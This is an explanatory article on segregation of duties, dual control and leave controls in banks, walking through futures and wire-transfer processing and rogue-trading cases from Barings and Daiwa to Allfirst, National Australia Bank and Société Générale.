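# Segregation of duties, dual control and mandatory leave in financial institutions

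## How a bank processes a sensitive transaction, and what can go wrong

Segregation of duties, dual control and mandatory leave are internal controls meant to prevent any single employee from misusing a bank's money and hiding it. Segregation of duties means giving incompatible tasks in one process to different people. Dual control means that an action can't go through without two people. Mandatory leave, also called block leave, requires an employee to be away for an unbroken stretch, usually two weeks, while someone else does the job. Job rotation, a related control, moves people out of a sensitive post after a fixed period. Companies that develop AI have a similar concern about employees who can access their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

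These controls are easiest to understand in trading and payments, where one employee can commit a large sum in seconds. Banks divide the staff around a trading desk by what they are allowed to do. The front office, which includes the traders, deals with clients or markets and commits the bank's money. The back office then confirms, settles and records the deals. Some banks also have a middle office, which supports the desk and checks its positions, risk limits and reported profit daily. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a manual for bank examiners, describes the middle office as an offshoot of the back office, equally independent of the dealers. Those pages date from February 1998, and the Federal Reserve lists July 2011 as the manual's last update. Software now does much of the copying and carrying they describe, but banks still divide the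 work in this way.

The general ledger is the bank's official set of accounts and underlies the work of all three offices. Traders also keep their own record, the blotter, which lists their deals in time order and the resulting position. Most checks on a trade compare two such records kept by people who do not report to each other.

### A futures trade

A futures contract is a standardised, exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose a trader expects share prices to rise and buys ten contracts on a stock index at 2,000 points, with each point worth $50. Each contract represents $100,000 of shares, so the ten represent $1 million.

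Before placing the order, the trader must check that it is within the bank's limits. The order goes to a broker and then to the exchange, and the systems time-stamp it. The trader may type 100 instead of 10 or sell instead of buy by mistake, or may deliberately ignore the limit. When two banks trade directly rather than on an exchange, their traders can also agree on a price away from the market and share the difference, so the Federal Reserve expects banks to compare time-stamped tickets with market prices at the time of the trade.

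Next the trader books the trade by entering it in the bank's systems. The entry, or trade ticket, gives the date and time, the other party, the instrument, the amount, the price and the settlement date. Someone in the back office verifies it. From then on the trader should take no part in the processing, except to compare the desk's positions with the back office's records. Booking is the first step at which a position can go missing from the bank's books. The trader can leave out the ticket, deliberately or by mistake, or can book the real purchase together with an invented sale of ten contracts, so that the risk reports show no net exposure while the bank still has $1 million of it.

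Confirmation means checking a trade's terms directly with the other party. On an exchange, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, a procedure that the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, calls clearing. If the two sides submit different prices or quantities, the trade cannot clear until they resolve the discrepancy. The bank's back office compares the broker's record of the trade with the trader's ticket.

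Traders should never handle confirmations, and the Federal Reserve illustrates why with a fraud suited to deals made directly between banks. The trader strikes a deal, posts the confirmation to the other bank and destroys every copy. The other bank's confirmation arrives addressed to the trader, who destroys that too, so nobody else at the bank knows that the position exists. To close it, the trader writes a ticket for the original deal and submits it with the ticket for the closing one, and the two cancel out. The scheme depends on the trader receiving the other bank's confirmation. If it goes to an independent department instead, the fraud comes to light immediately, in the Federal Reserve's judgement. That is a little optimistic, since it assumes that the other bank sends its confirmation and that the department follows up on any that match nothing in its files.

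At the end of the day, the bank values its positions. For futures, the exchange sets one settlement price for everyone. According to *Mark-to-Market*, a lesson from the exchange operator CME Group, staff set the corn futures price from trading between 13:14 and 13:15 Central Time. The bank's control staff use the settlement price to calculate the day's profit or loss, which leaves a trader little room to overstate the result. A tailor-made option that nobody else trades has no exchange price, so the bank values it with a model, and whoever supplies the model's assumptions can change the result. The Federal Reserve lists heavy reliance on traders' own inputs as a common deficiency and asks for prices from independent sources.

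The valuation then turns into cash, through margin. Margin is the deposit that stands behind a futures position. It is not a down payment, and CME Group's *Margin* puts it at typically 3 to 12 percent of a contract's value. There are two levels: initial margin, which the bank deposits to open the position, and maintenance margin, the least it must keep in the account. In a worked example, CME Group sets them at $4,000 and $3,200 a contract. On those figures the bank deposits $40,000 for its ten contracts, and if the balance falls below $32,000 the broker issues a margin call, a demand to bring it back up to $40,000. Suppose the index falls:

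| Day | What happens | Gain or loss | Balance at the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Trader buys ten at 2,000; settlement price 1,990 | −$5,000 | $35,000 |
| Tuesday | Settlement price 1,980 | −$5,000 | $30,000, so the broker calls for $10,000 |
| Wednesday | Bank pays the call; trader sells ten at 1,985 | +$2,500 | $42,500 |

CME Group's *Money Calculations for CME-cleared Futures and Options* (2015) defines the daily gain or loss on a new trade as the difference between the trade price and that day's settlement price. For a position held overnight, it is the difference between one settlement price and the next. The daily amounts add up to the same total as a single calculation from the first price to the last. In this case, a loss of 15 points at $50 per point on ten contracts comes to $7,500.

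A losing position is hard to hide because the broker keeps demanding margin payments that someone at the bank has to make. The back office should pay only after matching each demand to positions in the bank's own books. A call for $10,000 on contracts that are not in the books is a clear warning. But a trader who also controls payments can send the money under a false description, and a careless clerk can pay whatever the broker asks for. The Federal Reserve therefore holds that people who execute trades should have no authority over margin payments and should not sign confirmations, clear transactions or reconcile records.

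Settlement is the final exchange of money, or of money for securities. In the example, Wednesday's sale offsets Monday's purchase, and the bank can take back the $42,500. Back-office staff handle the payment and post it to the ledger. Money can go to the wrong account, by mistake or on purpose, and someone who both moves the money and writes the ledger entry can make the payment look correct. The Federal Reserve's procedures therefore require one back-office employee to make the accounting entry and another to pay or receive the money, with separate reporting lines.

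The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference. A back-office employee who did not enter the trades compares the trader's position sheet with the ledger, and the ledger with the broker's statement. In the US, the rule in *Monthly and confirmation statements*, published in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), requires futures brokers to send monthly statements to customers with active accounts. Margin calls are daily, so a busy desk needs to reconcile far more often than once a month. The usual careless mistake is to attribute every difference to timing without investigating. A dishonest reconciler who can also change the entries will adjust one record until it agrees with the other. The broker's statement is hard to alter if it goes straight from the broker to the reconciler without passing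 through the trader's desk.

### An outgoing wire transfer

A wire transfer is an electronic payment from one bank to another, usually for a large or urgent sum. The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable" in its procedures for examiners, *Wire Transfers* (2025). A single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. Nearly all the useful checking therefore has to happen before the bank releases the payment, whereas futures losses build up over days and leave records along the way.

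The process starts before a customer requests a transfer, when an administrator creates user accounts on the wire system and sets what each user may do. This produces a list of users and their roles. An administrator who can also send payments could create an account for a fictitious employee and use it to approve transfers, so the FDIC tells examiners to check that administrators cannot transact. Examiners also check that nobody who can send wires holds more than one set of credentials, and that people who have left the bank are off the list. If an administrator forgets to delete a former employee's account, someone else could use it.

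Suppose a company asks its bank to send $2 million to a supplier. The employee who takes the instruction must check that it is genuine, perhaps with a callback, a phone call to the customer on a number already on file. The bank also keeps a list of the people who may give orders for that customer. According to separate FDIC procedures on funds transfers, a prudent list limits how much each person can move. The employee keeps the request and a note of how the bank verified it. A hurried employee may act on a forged email, while a dishonest one may invent the request and the verification note, or add an unauthorized signature to the customer's file.

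The instruction then passes to the wire room, the unit that originates, transmits and receives payment orders. An employee creates a pending payment order by entering the amount, the receiving bank and the beneficiary's account. The employee could accidentally add a zero, turning $2 million into $20 million, or deliberately change the account number to send the money to a friend. If the account number is changed in the stored template for a recurring payment, every later payment also goes to the wrong account. Systems can catch some of these problems automatically, through dollar limits for each employee, restrictions on the time of day or destination country, and extra steps for beneficiaries the bank has never paid before.

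A second employee reviews the pending order and releases it, and the system logs both names. The review is useful only if the second employee checks the order against the customer's original instruction. A payment to the wrong account can look normal on the screen, so someone who checks only the screen will approve it. The review also fails if a dishonest approver has agreed beforehand to let the payment through, even though the log still shows two names.

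After sending the order, the bank debits the customer's account and posts the payment to the ledger. An employee covering up a theft might debit an account whose owner seldom checks it. Someone later reconciles the day's payments, and the FDIC asks that they use records from outside the wire system, because a person who has corrupted that system will have corrupted its reports too. Reconciliation at this stage can expose a false payment but cannot recover the money.

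In less complex institutions, wire-room staff generally have other duties too, according to *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)* from the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators. Where a bank has too few employees to keep the roles apart, the FDIC has its examiners look for a compensating control, a substitute check such as a second approval on each payment.

### Mistakes and fraud, acts and cover-ups

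Mistakes and fraud often occur at the same steps, and banks defend against both with largely the same procedures. The Federal Reserve justifies an independent back office as a way to avoid costly recording mistakes and to reduce fraud and embezzlement. An ordinary comparison of records will find most mistakes, which can occur in any record on any day. But a fraudster knows which reports the back office reads and when, and arranges the false entries accordingly. A bank whose reconciliations catch typing errors every week therefore has little evidence about whether they would catch a trader who understands them.

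Fraud also has two parts: completing the harmful action, such as buying past the limit or releasing the payment, and concealing it, such as by destroying the confirmation or inventing the offsetting sale. How much each part matters depends on the transaction. In the futures example, the bank had lost $5,000 by Monday evening, and a manager who learned of an unauthorised position that night could have closed it with a loss of about that much. Concealment lets such a loss grow. With a wire, most of the damage occurs when the payment is released, and concealment mainly gives the thief time to get away or do it again.

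Controls also differ in when they act. Preventive controls, such as the wire system's dollar limit and the second approver, stop an action before it takes effect. Detective controls, such as reconciliation and independent valuation, find it afterwards. Confirmation falls between the two, because the trade already binds the bank when the back office checks it, but the money has often not yet moved. Detective controls can also prevent some misconduct by deterring employees who expect to be caught, but they do not stop someone who plans to have left the country by the time the records fail to match.

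Each family of controls limits a dishonest employee in a different way. Separation of duties removes the ability to conceal. The trader can still buy the ten contracts, but other people handle the confirmation, the margin call and the ledger. Dual control removes the ability to complete the action alone, which suits the wire because discovering the fraud later is of so little use. Leave and rotation assume that both may already have failed, and remove the ability to keep concealing. The employee has to explain a false position again at each margin call and monthly statement, and during two weeks of leave someone else takes the broker's calls.

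## Segregation of duties: keeping authority, custody and records apart

Segregation of duties means giving four functions to different people: authorising a transaction, holding or moving the asset, recording what happened, and reconciling the record with outside evidence. Ferroni (2022), in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, takes these functions from ISACA, a professional association of information-systems auditors, which calls them authorization, custody, recording and verification. Under ISACA's definition, no employee or group of employees should be able to commit and conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of their duties. Separation cannot guarantee this for a group, because two people who each hold one function can collude.

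Some auditors use a shorter list that omits reconciliation. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025) names only authorising, recording and custody, but one of its examples of incompatible duties is signing cheques and reconciling the bank account.

On a trading desk, the trader authorises transactions by placing orders that commit the bank. Custody means control over whatever changes hands: margin payments, settlement money, and any shares or bonds that the bank keeps in an account at another firm. Recording means making the official entry in the bank's books. In a payments team, authorising means accepting a customer's instruction as genuine, and custody means being able to send money out through the wire system.

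Four functions make six pairs, and each pair opens the way to a different fraud:

| Functions in the same hands | On a trading desk | In a payments team |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and custody | A trader buys past the limit and pays the margin calls without asking anyone. | An employee accepts an invented instruction and sends the money to a friend. |
| Authorising and recording | A trader buys contracts and enters an invented sale that cancels them in the books. | An employee accepts a payment to a company he secretly owns and posts it as a supplier's bill. |
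| Authorising and reconciling | A trader leaves a losing trade out of the books and explains away the broker's statement as a timing difference. | An employee accepts an invented instruction and later ticks the payment off as matched. |
| Custody and recording | A settlement clerk moves bonds to an outside account and posts a sale that never took place. | A clerk sends out money from a seldom-used account and posts it as the customer's withdrawal. |
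| Custody and reconciling | A clerk sells the bank's bonds and alters the outside statement so that they still appear on it. | A clerk diverts a payment and reports that the day's totals agree. |
| Recording and reconciling | A clerk overstates a trader's profit for a share of the bonus and signs off the comparison. | A clerk credits her own customer account in the ledger, marks the entry as matched and withdraws the money. |

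Some of these pairs are more dangerous than others. Someone who only records and reconciles can't touch the money directly, so they need an accomplice or an account to withdraw from. Someone with authority and custody can do the most damage in a day, but the books stay accurate, and whoever reconciles them should notice the next morning. That is usually soon enough to deal with an unauthorized futures position, but most wires can't be recovered by then.

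Taken literally, the matrix requires four people on every transaction, but Ferroni applies it in a way that needs fewer. He lists every activity in a process, labels each one with its function, and marks a conflict only where the same person or department performs different functions on the same asset. For instance, a purchasing department may approve an internal request form and then write the order to the supplier, because he counts the form and the order as separate assets. This keeps the matrix usable in a large firm. On a trading desk, however, the asset to protect is the desk's whole position, and it would be a mistake to treat each trade as a separate asset, because a real purchase and an invented sale can each look proper when checked alone.

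### Static and dynamic separation

A bank can apply the matrix to people or to transactions. Under static separation, a person who holds one role never holds the other, so a trader never works in settlement. Under dynamic separation, one person may hold both roles but may not act in both on the same transaction.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, uses the issuing of a cheque to explain dynamic separation of duties. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. A clerk can prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but the system rejects any attempt to do both for the same voucher. Fraud would therefore require two clerks and a supervisor to collude.

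Computer security has called this kind of protection "separation of privilege" since 1975. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Different people or organisations can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. The principle concerns a single lock, though, so it is closer to dual control than to the matrix above, and it does not help decide which jobs conflict.

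A 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, comparing military with commercial security, came closer to banking practice. Several computing bodies responded by sponsoring a three-day workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers. Clark and Wilson considered two mechanisms central to how businesses control fraud and error. The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets staff change data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. The second is separation of duty. Nash and Poland's 1990 paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, restates the definition as dividing every operation into subparts and requiring a different person to execute each one.

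Clark and Wilson wanted separation of duties because a computer can't verify events outside the system. It can check that an invoice adds up, but not that the goods arrived. If one employee records the delivery and another authorises the payment, the firm at least has two people's word that the goods arrived.

They turned the idea into a rule for software, which they numbered E2. The system keeps a list of relations of the form

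(UserID, TPᵢ, (CDIₐ, CDI_b, CDI_c, …))

where TP is an approved program and the CDIs are the protected data items that the program may touch on that user's behalf. The system runs a program only if the list contains a matching relation. A bank's list might let a trader use the order-entry program on the desk's order file, and contain nothing that lets the trader post to the general ledger. The protection is only as good as the list. If an administrator gives one user both relations, the software will let that user do both jobs.

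Clark and Wilson at first described separation in static terms, with each user confined to certain sets of programs. Nash and Poland thought this too rigid for most offices. In their example, a data-entry clerk enters an invoice, a purchasing officer verifies it and a supervisor authorises payment. When invoices pile up, it makes sense for an idle purchasing officer to help enter them, and the firm loses no protection as long as someone else verifies those invoices. Their rule therefore lets a user perform a transaction on an item if the user has permission for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on that item. To enforce this, the system attaches a label to each invoice that records who carried out each step.

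Rigid rules also tempt people to break them. Nash and Poland describe a lunch break in which the only person present who may authorise an invoice has already worked on it. If the system refuses the authorisation, they warn, staff will borrow each other's passwords. They would let a second employee redo the earlier step under his or her own name so that the first can authorise the invoice. Sandhu would go further and let the system change the recorded name without anyone re-entering the data. That seems risky, at least when a junior employee takes over a senior colleague's entry, because a clerk who accepts a supervisor's entry without reading it leaves the supervisor in control of both steps.

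Dynamic separation works better for short-lived records than for long-lived ones. Sandhu distinguishes a voucher, which passes through a few steps and disappears, from an account, which stays open for years and takes hundreds of entries. A system can require a different person at every step of a voucher, but no firm has enough clerks to use a new person for every entry in an account. His design therefore controls the account through the vouchers that change it.

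Dynamic separation suits wire transfers, which are like vouchers. A trading position is more like an account, so static separation is safer for a trading desk. If a bank let traders verify one another's tickets but not their own, no single trade would break the rule. But each trader would know exactly what the verifiers look at, and would have a reason to go easy on a colleague who would be checking that trader's own trades the next day.

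Separation of duties still has a purpose when software makes the decisions. Sandhu would use separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, and would forbid any one programmer to modify all three. In software development, Ferroni similarly treats operations staff as custodians of the live system and keeps developers out of that role.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after losses from Nick Leeson's trading at a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. The official British account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, had asked for the inquiry and set out its findings to Parliament on the day the report was published (Hansard, 1995). The Board had no access to some of the documents in Singapore, and Leeson declined to co-operate.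 It could not determine his motives or whether he was acting alone. His solicitors called its conclusions inaccurate in various respects but gave no details.

Leeson joined the subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and he also ran its back office. According to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*, he had worked his way up through settlements and had developed and installed the back-office system himself.

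Leeson's authorised business was arbitrage between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. He was to buy contracts on one and sell matching contracts on the other, earning a small difference in price. If the market fell, a gain on one exchange would offset a loss on the other, so Barings regarded the business as low-risk. For two and a half years he also took one-sided positions that he had no authority to take. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that by early 1995 he was betting that Japanese shares would rise, that Japanese government bonds would fall, and that share prices would stay calm. For the bet on calm he had sold options, which brought in fees immediately but exposed the bank to unlimited losses if the market moved sharply. From about mid-January, Japanese share prices fell, at times steeply.

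He hid the losses in account 88888, an error account. Such accounts hold mistaken trades, such as a purchase that should have been a sale, until someone sorts them out. According to the Herald, he kept the account from London, sent in false reports, misrepresented profits, and made up trades and accounting entries. According to leaked papers by investigators acting for the bank's administrators, the Singapore staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and give Leeson the other (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995, *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*). He also lied to the external auditors and gave false information to the Singapore exchange.

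Leeson therefore authorised the trades and controlled both the records of them and the comparison of those records with the exchange's. Custody was the one function he did not fully control, because the exchanges required margin on his losing positions and he did not have enough money in Singapore to pay it. Most of the money came from London, which sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. By the end he had received £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer's figures.

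The hidden loss was a little over £20 million at the end of 1993 and over £200 million at the end of 1994. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. The loss reached £827 million at the collapse, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. A quarter of the gross loss arose on a single day.

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson, as a trader, give up responsibility for the back office, but managers did not carry this out. In October the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, went to Singapore to question Leeson about his futures trading, but at the last minute Leeson arranged to be in London. Managers discussed another visit in November, but Hawes did not return until 6 February 1995, less than three weeks before the bank failed. By the time of that visit, the head of the Singapore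 office had accepted that someone else should take over settlements.

Earlier action would probably have saved Barings. It had capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought the loss at the end of 1994 might not have brought the group down. According to The Independent's summary of the official findings, the bank could certainly have survived discovery then, though at great expense and embarrassment. The loss was presumably smaller still in August 1994, when the auditors gave their advice.

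### What London could still have caught

Even with Leeson in both jobs, managers in London could have found him out in several ways. The most direct was to match each request for margin money to positions in the bank's own books, as any back office should. Clarke told Parliament that if managers had examined the information sent to support the requests, they should have found it meaningless.

A full reconciliation would also have exposed the loss early. Gleeson and Eisenhammer put the unreconciled sum on Barings' books at £22 million at the end of 1993, when the hidden loss was just over £20 million. The two figures come from different investigations and may not measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough to suggest that anyone who traced the unreconciled sum would have found most of the loss while it was still small. By 24 February 1995 the unreconciled sum was £306 million.

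Hawes kept asking for this reconciliation. Around the turn of the year, the bank gave the task to Leeson himself and Simon Jones, the regional operations director, according to an account of the administrators' investigation in The Independent. It also asked another executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined. Jones was also finance director of the Singapore subsidiary and had ultimate responsibility for its internal controls. Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002) reports that a professional tribunal later severely reprimanded him and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs.

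Managers in London generally believed that they were lending the money to clients of the Singapore office, so they could have treated it as a credit problem instead. That would have meant loans of more than £300 million against client collateral of only about £31 million, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed them. The committee could have asked who the clients were and whether they could repay without knowing anything about futures.

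The profits were another warning. At one point Leeson's arbitrage appeared to generate more than 60 percent of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide. Competition from other firms tends to close the price gap that arbitrage exploits, so a very large and steady profit from a riskless trade needs explaining. The Board thought managers should have regarded these profits as abnormal long before the collapse. Checking for abnormal profits is weaker than reconciliation, though, because it would have led to questions, which Leeson was practised at avoiding.

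Some information about account 88888 was available in London, but nobody there analysed it. An official report quoted in The Independent called prior knowledge of the account "hardly crucial", because managers could have learnt of it as soon as they took any steps to investigate. They learnt of it within hours of Leeson disappearing.

Barings' managers had a partial excuse for not being alarmed by heavy trading and large margin payments, but none for sending the money without asking which trades it was for. The authorised business was itself very large, and it ran through four subsidiaries that Barings sometimes treated as clients and sometimes as part of the group. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought this camouflage helped to explain the lack of alarm. Larger volumes do need larger deposits, even when the trades offset each other, so the totals looked plausible.

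### Poor management or one missing control?

The many failures in London raise the question of whether the lack of segregation of duties was central to the collapse. The Board attributed the collapse to a near-total failure of controls and to managerial confusion. Opening a debate recorded in Hansard (1995), Lord Eatwell included "a total management failure at Barings" among the report's three causes. Leeson reported through more than one line of management, and for the whole of 1994 nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for what he did. Coopers & Lybrand, the subsidiary's external auditors in Singapore, judged its controls satisfactory. On this view, a bank run so badly would have lost the money some other way, and the overlap of two jobs in one small office was a symptom of the wider mismanagement.

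Several separate checks could have stopped Leeson, and he needed all of them to fail. Management was also at fault for not separating duties, since the auditors had recommended it six months before the bank collapsed. Barings is therefore poor evidence that any single control would have been enough.

The case better supports the narrower claim that an independent back office would have found Leeson's hidden positions, even with the same inattentive managers in London. A back-office head in Singapore who reported to someone other than Leeson would have received the exchange's statements for every account, including 88888, and found large open positions that were missing from the reports to London. This ordinary comparison of two records would have required neither suspicion of a star trader nor an understanding of arbitrage. Senior managers might still have ignored the news, as they ignored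 much else, but an open position in an undisclosed account is much harder to leave for another month than an unexplained balance.

If Barings had only given someone else the title of settlements manager, that person would still have reported to Leeson, who was general manager and could have ordered the same shredding. That would have been management override, in which a senior person uses authority to set a control aside. Clear segregation of duties was one of the Board's five lessons for management, and the Board called it fundamental to any effective control system. The lessons also included clear responsibility for each business and prompt action on what auditors find, and they depend on one another. Later rogue traders ran up large losses at banks whose offices were formally separate, which suggests that separation alone would not have been enough at Barings.

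### Daiwa's New York branch

A few months after Barings fell, the Japanese bank Daiwa discovered that Toshihide Iguchi, an employee at its New York branch, had held a similar combination of jobs for much longer. He had worked in the branch's securities custody department before he began trading US government bonds in 1984, and he kept control of the custody records afterwards.

Another New York bank, Bankers Trust, held the bonds that belonged to the branch and its customers. When Iguchi lost money, he sold some of these bonds to cover the loss and falsified the Bankers Trust statements to hide the sales. Customers still expected interest on the bonds he had sold, so he sold more to pay them. In the matrix, Iguchi combined authority with custody, recording and reconciliation. He could decide on a trade, take the assets to pay for it, and falsify the outside statements that would have exposed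 him.

The fraud lasted about eleven years and cost roughly $1.1 billion. No auditor or bank examiner uncovered it. It ended in July 1995, when Iguchi, who later went to prison, confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president. Daiwa did not tell the US authorities until September, and in November they ordered the bank to close its American operations. In February 1996 Daiwa pleaded guilty to charges that included hiding the losses from regulators, and agreed to pay a $340 million fine.

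Iguchi lasted more than four times as long as Leeson, probably in part because he could raise cash without asking head office. Leeson could meet the margin calls on his losses only by asking London for money, and each request gave someone outside Singapore another chance to investigate. Iguchi had other people's bonds to sell, so his losses put no comparable strain on head office. For the same reason, the objection about general mismanagement has less force against Daiwa. Its managers in Japan had no stream of unexplained funding requests to question, and they most needed the true Bankers Trust statement to reach an employee who did not work for Iguchi.

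## Separate offices, failed checks: rogue trading from Allfirst to UBS

Barings and Daiwa each let one man hold jobs that should have been divided among several people. Later rogue traders, meaning traders who take unauthorised positions and hide them, worked at banks that had already separated those jobs: Allfirst, National Australia Bank, Société Générale, UBS and Macquarie. The traders did not run the back offices at these banks, but their false trades still went undetected.

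A back office is formally independent if its staff do not report to the traders they check. To be effectively independent, the staff also need evidence that the trader has not handled, and they need to be able to keep questioning a trade after the trader has explained it. At Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS, control staff noticed oddities in the false trades, asked the trader about them, and usually accepted his explanation.

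### Allfirst

Allfirst was a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). In February 2002 it discovered that John Rusnak, who traded currencies with the bank's own money, had lost $691.2 million. Eugene Ludwig, a former US Comptroller of the Currency, led the investigation (AIB, 2002). Its findings appear in Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), usually known as the Ludwig report. The investigators called their work preliminary because they had thirty days and no power to compel testimony, and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

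Rusnak lost heavily in about 1997 by betting that the yen would rise, and he hid the losses with invented options. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, for which the buyer pays a premium. For example, Rusnak might record that he had sold an option to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million and bought a matching one from the same bank for the same premium, so no cash was due. The option he had supposedly sold expired that day, while the one he had supposedly bought had about a month to run. By the next morning the liability had dropped off the books, and Allfirst appeared to own an option worth $10 million, which hid $10 million of real losses. When that option neared its end, he replaced it with a new pair.

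Anyone who looked closely at a pair could have seen that it made no sense, because an option with a month left should cost more than one that expires today. A phone call to the bank in Tokyo would have shown whether the trades were real. Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade, but Rusnak persuaded the back-office employee responsible that these pairs needed no confirmation because no money changed hands. Accepting this argument also spared the employee from calling Tokyo or Singapore in the middle of the night. The employee said that a meeting in early 2000 had approved skipping the confirmations, but the investigators could not find anyone to corroborate this, and the practice had begun well before then.

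Other checks also relied on Rusnak. The middle office valued his positions with exchange rates that passed through his own computer, because Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. In July 2000 an analyst in another department wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." The following spring she and a colleague found that the cells for the yen and the euro, his two main currencies, had been linked to something other than the market feed. The bank did not switch to a safer method until October 2001, and nobody went back to check the earlier rates, which Rusnak had been falsifying.

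The auditors also came close to catching Rusnak. In August 2000 they checked whether the back office had confirmed a sample of 25 transactions. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fake, but the sample included only one currency option, and it was genuine. With two in the sample, the chance of drawing at least one fake would have been about 75 percent. The hidden loss was $300.8 million at the end of that year, so catching him by then would have saved Allfirst more than half of the eventual total.

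Allfirst's front, middle and back offices each had their own head, but all three reported to the treasurer, who was responsible both for making the trading profitable and for controlling it. Back-office staff thought managers favoured traders because traders made the money. According to documents from the time, Rusnak's abusive behaviour included threats to have people fired. When the head of the back office collected emails about his behaviour, the treasurer called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect.

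Sometimes it was unclear who was responsible for investigating a problem. Rusnak once exceeded a $100 million limit on dealings with another bank by $86 million, and staff attributed it to "trader error". The middle office and the credit department each believed the other was supposed to investigate.

The fraud ended when a back-office supervisor enforced the ordinary rule that trades must be confirmed. In December 2001 he noticed two tickets without confirmations and, by his account, told the employee to confirm all such trades. At the end of January he found twelve unconfirmed trades and ordered the employee to call the Asian banks that night. The banks they reached either had no record of the options or did not trade options. Rusnak then supplied twelve written confirmations, which he had made on his computer and saved in a file labelled "fake docs". Rusnak's manager agreed that they looked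 odd, but warned that the back office would lose jobs if the scrutiny drove Rusnak to quit.

Rusnak also offered to give staff the phone number of the broker who had supposedly arranged the trades, but fortunately they did not rely on it. AIB's chief executive said he still believed people outside the bank had helped Rusnak, according to The Irish Times' *Ludwig report on AIB scandal causes heads to roll at Allfirst*, and the Ludwig report leaves that possibility open. An accomplice at a brokerage could have vouched for a trade that did not exist, so outside confirmation is much stronger when the bank finds the other party's contact details itself.

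### National Australia Bank

In January 2004 National Australia Bank, then the country's largest, reported a loss of A$180 million on currency options. According to *Internal control of derivatives* (Rajwade, 2004), managers were highly confident that the loss would grow no further, but the true figure was A$360 million. Four traders had hidden their losses with false trades, and the back office had stopped checking internal option trades. The bank had dropped this check where it had the least protection, because an internal trade has no outside counterparty who may complain.

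The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) both investigated National Australia Bank (NAB). According to *NAB releases Apra report*, an article on Risk.net, the regulator said controls had failed "at every level" and criticised line managers for ignoring warnings from the bank's market-risk system. The front office dismissed risk management in favour of the view that "profit is king". *Report damns NAB’s internal controls while regulator demands changes* reports that the traders routinely exceeded their limits and that the bank had no formal policy for handling breaches, so a breach produced only a message that a manager could ignore.

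APRA raised concerns about risk management with National Australia Bank's directors in January 2003, a year before the losses came out, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). *How to Lose Millions in Speculative Currency Trading* (Singh, 2004) describes how a fellow trader in Melbourne eventually exposed the positions. The Allfirst investigators had argued that traders who work in teams are less likely to go astray than someone trading alone, as Rusnak did. The National Australia Bank case offers some evidence both for and against this view, since four people on one desk broke the rules together but a colleague nearby was able to see and report it.

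### Société Générale

On 24 January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had lost the bank €4.9 billion. The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's own inspectors. They had access to the bank's systems and emails, but they were its employees, and the criminal investigation kept them from questioning an important witness.

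Kerviel had started in the bank's middle office and knew how it checked trades. His job as a trader was to manage turbo warrants, a type of option the bank sold to clients, and to hedge the risk they created. He was supposed to take little risk on the market's direction, and his whole desk had a limit of €125 million. In 2005 and 2006 he took hidden positions that reached about €140 million, mostly in shares. In 2007 he moved into share index futures, and his hidden positions became far larger.

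| Date | Hidden position in index futures | Around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | about €850 million, short | Kerviel's direct manager had just resigned. |
| End of March 2007 | about €5.5 billion, short | The desk still had no direct manager. |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion, short | That month accountants had queried differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in his trades with a subsidiary. |
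| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, short | The exchange wrote to the bank about his trading in November. |
| 31 December 2007 | none | He was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion. |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, long | Staff were asking about eight trades that did not exist. |

The bank closed the last position between 21 and 23 January, losing €6.4 billion. Kerviel had made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion.

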